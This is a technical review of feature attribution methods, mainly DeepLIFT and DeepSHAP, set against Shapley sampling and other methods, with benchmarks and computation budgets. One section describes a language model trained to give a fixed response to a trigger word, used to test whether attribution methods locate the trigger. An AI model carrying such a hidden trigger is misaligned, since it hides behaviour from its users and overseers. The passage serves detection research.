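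The small differences on trained networks suggest that replacing DeepLIFT's propagation rules with direct estimates of Shapley values brings little benefit in these tests. The two methods may still have produced different attributions, because the correct answers in this benchmark are not always Shapley values. Suppose a feature x has a weight of 1 when a category is 0 and a weight of 3 when it is 1. If both equal 1 and the reference is zero, the output rises from 0 to 3. The Shapley values are 2 for x and 1 for the category, which triples the weight but has no effect without x. Gradient times input gives x the full 3 and had no error on the hand-built version of this test, so the benchmark must also assign 3 to x and count the exact Shapley values as wrong.

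KernelSHAP's poor results are not evidence against Shapley values either. KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same attributions when they use the same reference, yet on the hand-built AND model KernelSHAP's error was 0.355 and sampling's was 0.010. Lee and colleagues attribute KernelSHAP's errors to its use of a linear model to explain a nonlinear one, but a more likely cause is that it used too few subsets of the features. Its regression returns exact Shapley values for any function if it includes every subset, and ten features have only 1,024 subsets.

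Shapley value sampling was clearly more stable than DeepLIFT. One test uses a function whose gradient changes abruptly and measures how much the attributions change when the input changes slightly. On the trained networks, this change was 17.5 for DeepLIFT and 1.0 for sampling.

Lee and colleagues also found a fault in the Captum software's version of DeepLIFT. Their test has features that raise the scores of all classes equally and so leave the probabilities unchanged. DeepLIFT should give these features no credit, but Captum's version had an average error of 62.9 when explaining the probabilities. The error fell to 0.99 when the researchers explained the scores before the softmax, and to 0 when they also subtracted the average contribution across classes, as Shrikumar and colleagues recommend. Captum wrongly subtracts this average when explaining probabilities and omits the subtraction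 when explaining scores.

This fault probably also affects DeepSHAP in Captum, which builds on the same DeepLIFT code. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* explained the scores before the softmax, which avoided the worst of the problem. *AttributionLab* explained the probabilities after the softmax, so a similar fault could have contributed to its sign errors if it used Captum.

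### Known features in artificial images

Other benchmarks train networks on artificial images in which the location of the relevant pixels is known. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) hides T-shaped and L-shaped blocks in images of 64 × 64 pixels. In the easiest task, the network has to tell which shape is present. In a harder one, the shape can appear anywhere and in any of four orientations. In another, both shapes are present, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether one is brighter and the other darker. The backgrounds are plain noise, smoothed noise or ImageNet photographs.

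The researchers explained linear, fully connected and convolutional networks with 16 methods, including DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP. Both used a single reference of zero, so the results cannot show any effect of averaging over several references. In most tests, DeepSHAP performed about as well as Shapley value sampling and Gradient SHAP, another fast approximation. No method was best overall. With smoothed noise, an edge detector that ignores the network beat nearly all methods on the two hardest tasks.

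Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, which turns some background pixels into suppressor variables. A suppressor variable is unrelated to the class by itself, but it helps a model remove noise from a useful feature. Suppose x₁ contains a signal of 1 plus noise of 0.5, and x₂ contains only the same noise. The model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly. With a reference of zero, the attributions are 1.5 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂, and both correctly describe what the model does. Clark and colleagues would count the attribution of x₂ as an error, because they treat only features related to the class as important.

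Their benchmark therefore partly measures whether an explanation describes the data, while DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP aim to explain the model. A low score is a reason for caution if a doctor wants to use attributions to find signs of a disease, but it does not prove that the attributions misrepresent the network. The networks may also have used only part of each shape. Two of the three scores allow for this by penalising missed pixels only lightly or not at all.

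Clark and colleagues describe zero as a common reference and cite a geoscience study by Mamalakis and colleagues, whose title begins "Carefully choose the baseline". Zero is reasonable for these images because the noise varies around zero. Ordinary photographs have no such neutral value, so the benchmark would probably understate the benefit of using many references for them.

### What hand-built models can prove

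A hand-built network can show that an attribution method is not always reliable, because one counterexample is enough, but it cannot show that the method is reliable in general. *AttributionLab* explicitly defines its test so that a method can fail it, but passing does not certify the method as reliable.

Whether a failure matters in practice depends on how closely the network resembles trained ones. One of the *AttributionLab* networks has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, similar in size to a small trained image classifier. But the main test uses a different network, in which each colour detector responds to one exact colour and ignores colours that differ by one step out of 255. Trained networks usually respond more gradually, because photographs rarely repeat exactly the same colour.

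*XAI-Units* shows that tests on hand-built models can make DeepLIFT look either worse or better than tests on trained ones. With cancelling features, DeepLIFT was worse than Shapley value sampling on the hand-built model but about equal on the trained one. For AND and OR, it was perfect on the hand-built models but no better than sampling on the trained ones. Hand-built models are therefore good for finding a possible fault and explaining its cause, but researchers still have to check how often it occurs after training.

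### Quality on time series

Time series differ from photographs because the order of the values matters and the networks often have recurrent or attention layers. In an early comparison described in *XAI Methods for Neural Time Series Classification* (2021), Arnout and colleagues (2019) changed the values that each method rated most relevant and measured the drop in the network's confidence. The drop was largest for DeepLIFT and LRP on convolutional networks, and for plain gradients and SHAP on LSTMs, a type of gated recurrent network. This fits the earlier finding that DeepLIFT can fail on gated networks.

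Later work covered more types of network. In 2023, Turbé and colleagues introduced an artificial dataset with four features. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) combined it with heart recordings and 19 other public datasets, and applied six methods, including DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, to convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks. Testing several types of network is essential, because Arnout and colleagues would have reached opposite conclusions about DeepLIFT if they had tested only convolutional networks or only LSTMs.

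Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared DeepLIFT with KernelSHAP on hospital records in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*. Their networks predicted death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. They trained three networks for each task: a recurrent network called StageNet, a version of it with an added attention layer, and a transformer. They explained the networks' predictions for about 1,000 randomly selected samples per task.

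The score is comprehensiveness multiplied by one minus sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted probability after removing the features with high attributions, and sufficiency is the drop after removing those with low attributions. If the two drops are 0.4 and 0.1, for example, the score is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The researchers then counted how often each method beat another over the nine combinations of task and network.

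| Better method | Compared with | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 |
| Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | 8 of 9 |
| Integrated gradients | KernelSHAP | 7 of 9 |
| KernelSHAP | Random attributions | 9 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | Random attributions | 6 of 9 |

KernelSHAP's 6 to 3 lead over DeepLIFT is weak evidence that it is better, because if the two methods were equally good, KernelSHAP would still win at least six of the nine comparisons about a quarter of the time. DeepLIFT's three losses to random attributions, all on networks with attention, are more worrying. Fan and colleagues think that attention layers partly compensate for changes in their inputs, which a method that works layer by layer can miss. DeepLIFT may also have lacked a suitable propagation rule for the products in attention layers.

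An image test by Lee and colleagues may show the same problem. They measured the share of attribution that fell on an object in front of a textured background. On a convolutional network, DeepLIFT and gradient times input gave slightly different results. On a vision transformer, their results were identical to three decimals, 0.708 with one set of images and 0.575 with another. The software probably had no DeepLIFT rules for the transformer's nonlinear units and used ordinary gradients instead.

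KernelSHAP doesn't use propagation rules, so its results do not show how well DeepSHAP would do on the clinical networks. DeepSHAP would probably share DeepLIFT's weakness on attention, however many references it used, but it would be faster than KernelSHAP. Fan and colleagues estimate that KernelSHAP would take 300 hours to explain all 137,778 mortality samples, or about eight seconds each. They estimate roughly 40 hours for integrated gradients with 50 steps, which needs about as many passes as DeepSHAP with 50 references.

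### Agreement between methods

Some studies only measure whether methods agree. High agreement does not establish quality, because two methods can agree by making the same mistake. Low agreement shows that at least one method is wrong if both are meant to measure the same thing. Methods with different references measure different things, so their results can differ without either being wrong.

Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, studied brain recordings from 70 people with major depression and 70 healthy people. Their convolutional network classified two-second segments from 19 electrodes, and its predictions for whole recordings were 91% accurate. They ran the experiment five times with different people in the test set. In each run, DeepSHAP used 40 random training segments as references. They chose 40 as a compromise,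 since fewer could make the attributions unstable and using all the training data would take too long.

The researchers averaged the absolute attributions for each electrode and compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. DeepSHAP had a τ of 0.36 to 0.44 with the other four methods, so it ordered about 70% of electrode pairs the same way they did. Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM had a τ of 0.93 with each other, or agreement on about 96% of pairs. This is unsurprising because the researchers supplemented Grad-CAM with gradient times input, which is closely related to integrated gradients.

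Šarčević and Frid attribute DeepSHAP's different rankings to its basis in Shapley values. The choice of references is an equally plausible cause, since DeepSHAP compared each segment with 40 real recordings, while integrated gradients used a flat signal or random noise. The samples also differed, since the researchers restricted integrated gradients to correctly detected cases but describe no such restriction for DeepSHAP. Running DeepSHAP with a single flat signal on the same segments would show how much of the disagreement comes from the 40 references.

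Šarčević and Frid also measured how evenly each method spread credit over the electrodes. DeepSHAP had the lowest Gini coefficient, 0.185 compared with 0.216 to 0.234 for the others. A low Gini coefficient normally means a more even spread, although they describe the result as more concentrated credit. An even spread would match the image results of Klein and colleagues, where DeepSHAP also concentrated credit less than DeepLIFT. All methods' attributions varied by similar amounts between the five runs, so using 40 references did not make DeepSHAP noticeably more consistent than methods without a reference set.

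Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, used DeepLIFT to explain a network that detects brief awakenings during sleep. They chose it partly because it needs little time and memory. Their reference was random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which they concede may distort the attributions for some of the signals. They also compared DeepLIFT with GradientSHAP, a different Shapley-based method. Agreement between the two methods would not show that the noise reference was suitable or that DeepSHAP would give the same result.

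In the main experiment, eight professional sleep scorers marked awakenings without help, with the network's suggestions alone, or with suggestions and explanations. When the scorers used the network to check their finished work, explanations improved their median performance by about 30% compared with suggestions alone. However, the explanations also included the network's confidence over time and its decision threshold, so Kraft and colleagues cannot attribute the improvement to DeepLIFT. The study shows that a display with single-reference attributions can help experts, but it does not show that using more references would improve the display.

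### Shuffled references for DNA

Shuffling the letters of a DNA sequence, as Shrikumar and colleagues did, can produce many references for explaining it. Each shuffle keeps the sequence's composition but destroys most of the patterns that proteins recognise. If a network responds both to a pattern and to a high share of the letters G and C, the effect of the G and C share is nearly the same in the original and the shuffled sequence, so the attributions mainly reflect the order of the letters. Averaging DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule over several shuffles is the same as DeepSHAP with a separate reference set for each input.

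If the reference is a single shuffled sequence and all four letters are equally common, each letter has a 25% chance of matching the reference at its position, in which case it receives no credit. In a pattern of eight letters, two therefore receive no credit on average, even if the network uses all eight. With ten shuffled references, a letter has only about a one-in-a-million chance of matching all of them.

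Chance still makes some letters look more important than others. The share of references that match a given letter has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points with ten shuffles and 4 points with 100. A pattern can also reappear in a reference by chance, since a particular six-letter pattern occurs in about 5% of random 200-letter sequences. A network that only detects whether the pattern is present would then give the same output for the input and the reference, so the pattern could lose its credit in that comparison. Averaging over several shuffles reduces this error, but a user who relies on one shuffle could miss the pattern completely.

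These calculations explain why several shuffles should be better than one, but they don't show that several shuffles are better than every single reference. The average letter frequencies, which Shrikumar and colleagues used in their DNA experiment, differ from the actual letter at every position and so leave no gaps. However, that reference is not a possible DNA sequence, and the network may respond to it unusually. Their experiment measured the effect of DeepLIFT's rules, not the effect of the number of references. A test of whether the extra computation helps would use the same rules throughout and compare letter frequencies with one, ten and 100 shuffles on sequences with known patterns.

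### Shapley values on text

For text, Lee and colleagues trained a language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word, then measured how much of the attribution fell on that word. They did not test DeepLIFT or DeepSHAP, but their results show how a Shapley-based score can differ from the expected answer. On the version of the model that responded most reliably, removing one word at a time gave the trigger all the attribution. Shapley value sampling gave it 0.67, KernelSHAP 0.14 and integrated gradients 0.04.

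The result for Shapley value sampling may be correct. If the output depended only on the trigger, every order of adding the words would give the trigger all the credit. Its share of 0.67 therefore suggests that other words also changed the probability of the response, at least when the trigger was absent. Removing one word at a time cannot show this, because the trigger is still present whenever another word is missing. That simpler method was better at finding the trigger and about ten times faster, but the Shapley values may have described more of the model's behaviour.

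## When the extra computation pays

A developer with time for 100 DeepLIFT runs per image could average over 100 references, use a different method or explain more images. To choose among these options, the developer needs to compare run times as well as the number of passes, because a graphics processor (GPU) can process many inputs at once.

### Measured run times

Guo and colleagues timed attribution methods on a machine with NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPUs. The table gives the average time to explain one image.

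| Method | Setting | DeiT on ImageNet | ResNet50 on retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | One gradient | 11.3 ms | 8.5 ms |
| Grad-CAM | One backward pass | 13.8 ms | 9.6 ms |
| DeepLIFT | One reference | 14.9 ms | 15.0 ms |
| KernelSHAP | 10 samples | 68.9 ms | 63.1 ms |
| Integrated gradients | 30 steps | 95.1 ms | 103.7 ms |
| LIME | 10 samples | 121.1 ms | 93.4 ms |
| Expected gradients | 40 samples | 124.9 ms | 122.3 ms |

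Their main run-time table omits DeepSHAP, but the other times allow an estimate. At 15 ms per reference, 40 references would take 0.6 seconds if processed one after another. Expected gradients took only 11 to 14 times as long to compute 40 gradients as to compute one, probably because the GPU processed many of them together. With the same saving, DeepSHAP would need about 0.2 seconds for 40 references. The saving shrinks when a large network or image fills the GPU's memory.

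KernelSHAP looks fast here only because it used 10 samples, too few for a regression to determine the attributions of hundreds of image patches. If its running time is proportional to the number of samples, 1,000 samples would take six to seven seconds per image.

For small networks, the extra computation hardly matters. DeepLIFT took 0.27 ms on a network that predicts age group from a few body measurements, so processing 100 references separately would take less than 30 ms.

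### A budget for 10,000 images

Each DeepLIFT run takes three passes, so explaining N images with n references takes 3Nn passes. Reusing the forward pass on each image reduces the total to N(1 + 2n). If all images share the same references, storing the forward passes on those too reduces it to N(1 + n) + n, but this requires enough memory for the activations of every reference.

| References | Passes without reuse | Image passes reused | Image and reference passes reused | Time at 15 ms per run, without reuse |
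|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 20,001 | 2.5 minutes |
| 10 | 300,000 | 210,000 | 110,010 | 25 minutes |
| 100 | 3,000,000 | 2,010,000 | 1,010,100 | 4.2 hours |

The times in the last column are upper estimates, since reuse and parallel processing would shorten them. KernelSHAP with 1,000 samples would take 17 to 19 hours for the same images.

Four hours is acceptable for a study that someone runs once. A service that explains a million images a day would need a single GPU for about four hours a day with one reference, but 17 GPUs running around the clock with 100 references processed separately.

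The value of extra references also depends on how the attributions will be used. If a researcher averages each feature's attribution over 10,000 images, with a new random reference for every image, the errors from the references largely cancel. The typical error of the average is σ/√10,000, a hundredth of the error for one image, so extra references add little. They help more when someone will look at the map of a single image, or when the researcher averages absolute attributions, because taking absolute values prevents positive and negative errors from cancelling.

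A small test can show how many references a single map needs. The user computes two DeepSHAP maps of the same image with separate random sets of references and calculates their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two maps are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. Each map consists of the map that unlimited references would give, plus random noise. If the squared length of the noise is q times that of the ideal map, then approximately:

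similarity between the two maps = 1 / (1 + q)

similarity of each map to the ideal map = 1 / √(1 + q)

A map's similarity to the ideal map is the square root of the similarity between two maps, and q is inversely proportional to the number of references. For example, if two maps with 10 references each have a similarity of 0.90, each has a similarity of about 0.95 to the ideal map. With 100 references, q would fall from 0.11 to 0.011 and the similarity between the two maps would rise to 0.99. If the first two maps already had a similarity of 0.99, more references would change almost nothing. The test measures sampling error but not bias.

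### LIFT-CAM and sampled Shapley values

Researchers have to compare DeepLIFT with nearly exact Shapley values to measure the bias. This takes too much computation for the pixels of a photograph, but *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (Jung and Oh, 2021) makes the comparison for the last convolutional layer of a network. This layer produces activation maps, each showing where in the image the network detected a certain pattern. Class activation mapping (CAM) methods, such as Grad-CAM, explain a prediction by multiplying each map by a coefficient and adding up the results. They then set negative values in the sum to zero and enlarge it to the size of the image.

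Jung and Oh treat each activation map as a player in a game and use its Shapley value as its coefficient. They represent an absent map by setting it to zero everywhere. Their method, LIFT-CAM, approximates these values by running DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule from the class score back to the activation maps, then summing the contributions within each map. This takes one backward pass.

The comparison used VGG16, a convolutional network whose last convolutional layer has 512 activation maps. Jung and Oh estimated the Shapley values by adding the maps in 10,000 random orders. Each order requires about 512 runs of the layers above the maps, so each image requires roughly five million. They calculated the cosine similarity between these values and LIFT-CAM's coefficients for 500 images from each of three datasets.

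Jung and Oh checked the sampled values by repeating the sampling. Two runs on ImageNet had an average similarity of 0.876 with one order and 0.987 with 10 orders. Taking square roots, as above, gives estimated similarities of 0.94 and 0.993 to the exact Shapley values. Repeated runs with 10,000 orders were practically identical, which justifies using their values as the standard.

| Method | Runs of the upper layers | ImageNet | VOC | COCO |
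|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | One backward pass | 0.489 | 0.404 | 0.441 |
| KernelSHAP | 512 | 0.708 | 0.507 | 0.536 |
| One random order (estimate) | About 512 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| LIFT-CAM | One backward pass | 0.980 | 0.918 | 0.924 |
| Ten random orders (estimate) | About 5,120 | 0.993 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| KernelSHAP | 5,120 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.969 |

By the same relation, LIFT-CAM is about as accurate as using three random orders on ImageNet and eight on VOC and COCO, two other collections of photographs. One backward pass therefore replaces roughly 1,700 runs of the upper layers on ImageNet and 4,000 on the other two. KernelSHAP can be more accurate, but only with thousands of samples.

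An experiment by Jung and Oh helps show whether coming closer to the Shapley values improves the attribution maps. They multiplied each image by its map, so that only the highlighted regions stayed visible, and measured the network's confidence. The table shows the share of images on which confidence rose and the average drop in confidence, counting rises as zero.

| Coefficients | Confidence rose, ImageNet | Confidence rose, VOC | Average drop, ImageNet | Average drop, VOC |
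|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random order | 25.9% | 37.4% | 28.2% | 22.9% |
| Ten random orders | 26.2% | 42.7% | 27.5% | 17.5% |
| 100 random orders | 26.4% | 43.6% | 27.5% | 16.7% |
| LIFT-CAM | 25.2% | 38.7% | 29.2% | 17.2% |

Most of the benefit of sampling comes from the first ten orders. On ImageNet, even a single order scored slightly better than LIFT-CAM, although its coefficients were probably further from the Shapley values. A closer approximation therefore does not always score better, though the gaps are at most one percentage point.

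This case tests the bias of DeepLIFT's rules but does not test the effect of averaging over references. Zero is the only reference for every activation map, so DeepSHAP would return the same coefficients as LIFT-CAM.

### Fewer nonlinear layers, less bias

LIFT-CAM is accurate because few nonlinear layers lie between the last activation maps and the class score. If all the upper layers are linear, the score is a weighted sum of the values in the maps:

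F(A) = b + Σₖ Σᵢⱼ Wₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j)

Here Aₖ(i, j) is the value of map k at position (i, j), and W contains the weights. Adding map k always changes the score by the sum of its own terms, no matter which other maps are present, so a single DeepLIFT run returns the exact Shapley values and sampling would waste computation. ResNets have this structure because only an average and a linear layer follow their last activation maps.

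In VGG16, the last convolutional layer is followed by max pooling and two hidden layers with ReLUs. A ReLU can make one feature map's contribution depend on the others, and the Rescale rule makes errors in such cases. When Jung and Oh applied DeepLIFT to earlier layers on ImageNet, there were more nonlinear units between those layers and the output, and the similarity fell.

| Layer of VGG16 | Similarity to sampled Shapley values |
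|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 0.980 |
| Second to last | 0.924 |
| Third to last | 0.879 |

Ten more convolutional layers lie between the third-to-last one and the pixels. The similarity may fall much further across those layers, though three layers are too few to predict how far. DeepLIFT's near-exact results at the top of a network therefore don't show that DeepLIFT or DeepSHAP is accurate on pixels.

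The final heatmap can also divide credit incorrectly even when the coefficients are exact. Suppose a ResNet has two activation maps with equal weights and average values of 4 and 1. At one position only the first map is active, and at another only the second is, each with a value of 4. Both positions contribute equally to the class score. But LIFT-CAM's coefficients are proportional to 4 and 1, so it highlights the first position four times as strongly. Grad-CAM gives both maps the same coefficient, so it highlights the positions equally.

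LIFT-CAM scored better than Grad-CAM on a ResNet50. On ImageNet, confidence rose for 41.0% of images with LIFT-CAM and 39.0% with Grad-CAM. The Shapley values identify which patterns mattered and the heatmap shows where they were, so a method that computes the values exactly may still be inexact about the locations.

### Explainers that move the cost to training

Another way to save time is to train a second network, an explainer, to predict the attributions, as FastSHAP and ViT Shapley do. Training takes a lot of computation, but each explanation then needs only one forward pass.

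Like KernelSHAP, FastSHAP uses the fact that Shapley values minimise a weighted squared error. KernelSHAP solves this minimisation problem again for every input, whereas FastSHAP trains the explainer to keep the error low over many inputs. According to the classification by Chen and colleagues, FastSHAP estimates conditional Shapley values and obtains the values of feature groups from a surrogate, a model trained to imitate the original when some features are missing. FastSHAP therefore differs from DeepSHAP in what it estimates as well as in speed, since DeepSHAP estimates marginal values.

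DeepFaith, the explainer by Guo and colleagues, is trained on attribution maps from existing methods and with a loss that rewards high correlations between attributions and changes in the output. It is not designed to estimate Shapley values. With DeiT, it took 3.1 ms to explain an ImageNet image, about a fifth of DeepLIFT's time.

The preparation can easily take more time than it saves. To create training examples for DeiT, Guo and colleagues applied 14 attribution methods to 20,000 images. The nine methods with published times take 0.57 seconds per image in total, or 3.2 hours for all 20,000, before any scoring or training. DeepFaith saves 11.8 ms per image compared with DeepLIFT, so it would have to explain almost a million images to recover those 3.2 hours. It would need about 94,000 images compared with expected gradients, and roughly 8,000 to 30,000 compared with DeepSHAP with 100 references,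 depending on how many references the GPU can process together.

Once trained, DeepFaith explains images without accessing the original network, so if developers change that network, the maps stay the same until they retrain the explainer. It would therefore fail the test with randomised weights. This makes it a poor choice for debugging a network during development, but it could suit a fixed network whose users need millions of explanations quickly.

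### Transformers and text

Transformers are harder for propagation methods to explain because of their attention layers. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, LRP, a propagation method, had a mean rank among 15 methods of between 4.5 and 5.4 for the convolutional networks, but 10.2 and 12.0 for the transformer DeiT. KernelSHAP, which needs no propagation rules, had mean ranks of 7.0 and 4.2 on DeiT.

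Guo and colleagues also tested text classifiers on film reviews (IMDb) and news articles (AGNews). The table gives mean ranks among nine methods over ten faithfulness scores, where a lower rank is better.

| Method | Reviews, LSTM | Reviews, transformer | News, LSTM | News, transformer | Time per text, news transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 6.1 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 0.8 ms |
| Occlusion | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 25.7 ms |
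| Integrated gradients, 20 steps | 3.3 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 58.5 ms |
| KernelSHAP, 10 samples | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 3.9 | 107.0 ms |

Occlusion, which removes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, ranked above DeepLIFT in all four tests. On the news transformer, it took 30 times as long as DeepLIFT, but less than half as long as integrated gradients and a quarter as long as KernelSHAP. Extra computation seems to help in these tests, although the slowest method was not the best.

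Two things weaken this result. The scores, like occlusion, work by removing parts of the text, which favours occlusion. The software may also have handled the signs of DeepLIFT's attributions inconsistently, as the image results suggested.

The case for good propagation rules is stronger for long texts, because occlusion needs about 1,000 runs for a text of 1,000 tokens, while DeepLIFT still needs three passes. However, these experiments do not show whether better rules help more than extra samples, because no experiment isolated the effect of one method's rules. A developer who wants to use DeepSHAP on a transformer should first check that the software has a rule for every layer, because if it lacks one for attention, each additional reference repeats the same error.

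### A procedure for choosing a method

Since results differ between datasets and networks, *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* recommends testing methods on the network in question. The 2024 version sets out six steps:

1. Choose a minimum standard, such as a map of random numbers, an edge detector or an existing method that the new one should beat.
2. Select the faithfulness scores. If no choice is obvious, run many scores on a few images, keep those that rank the methods consistently, and drop those that duplicate others.
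3. Randomise the network's weights and discard methods whose maps hardly change.
4. Compute the selected scores for the remaining methods on a larger set of images.
5. Test which methods do significantly better than the minimum standard, and by how much.
6. Compare the best candidates in pairs and weigh the win rates against the computation each method needs.

Step 2 requires some care. Gevaert and colleagues drop scores with a Krippendorff's α below 0.3, but a score just above this limit still ranks methods quite inconsistently. They also calculate α across all methods, so a score can have a high α because it always separates coarse maps from detailed ones, yet be useless for separating DeepSHAP from DeepLIFT. To choose between these two, users should recalculate α with only them included.

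The test can take more computation than the explanations. With 100 references, Max-Sensitivity's 50 repeat runs take 10,050 passes per image, or about 2.6 million for 256 images. Explaining all 10,000 images in the earlier budget takes 2.0 million passes with the same kind of reuse. Someone with a job of that size could leave out Max-Sensitivity or test on fewer images. Scores such as Deletion take much less computation because they require computing each map only once.

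### The ImageNet example

Gevaert and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on ImageNet. In the 2022 version, they compared DeepSHAP with Grad-CAM after both had done well against random maps. Grad-CAM did better on most scores, but DeepSHAP was clearly better on IROF and on the deletion version of Minimal Subset. They concluded that the two maps might contain complementary information, but that a developer might use only Grad-CAM because it needs far less computation.

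Grad-CAM's loss on IROF is surprising, because masking whole segments should suit its coarse maps. Perhaps averaging DeepSHAP's attributions within each segment removes much of their noise and leaves a good ranking of regions. If so, users could improve DeepSHAP's maps by averaging them within segments, without further passes through the network.

The 2024 version reports a more even result, with some scores favouring DeepSHAP and others Grad-CAM. It also compares methods within each type of map. DeepSHAP scored better than DeepLIFT, so it represented the detailed methods in the final comparison. Most differences between the coarse methods, KernelSHAP and Grad-CAM, were not significant, and the rest did not consistently favour either one, so Grad-CAM was chosen because it needs less computation. Gevaert and colleagues now suggest showing both DeepSHAP and Grad-CAM maps, or only Grad-CAM if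 computation is limited.

This example leaves out a fast alternative, running DeepLIFT together with Grad-CAM. By Guo and colleagues' timings, the two together take 25 to 29 ms per image, less than DeepSHAP takes with two references processed separately. A user would get a detailed map from DeepLIFT and a coarse one from Grad-CAM. DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP were about equally far from random maps on ImageNet, so replacing DeepSHAP with DeepLIFT might lose little.

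The procedure also treats DeepSHAP as a single method, although the computation it needs depends on the number of references. A developer could instead enter DeepSHAP with 1, 10 and 100 references as three candidates, drawing the single reference from the same set, and add DeepLIFT with a blank image. If 10 references beat one but 100 bring no further gain, the developer can use 10 and save 90% of the computation that 100 would need. If the blank image does as well as 10 references, DeepLIFT with that image is enough. In each comparison, the developer should look at the average difference in score as well as the win rate.
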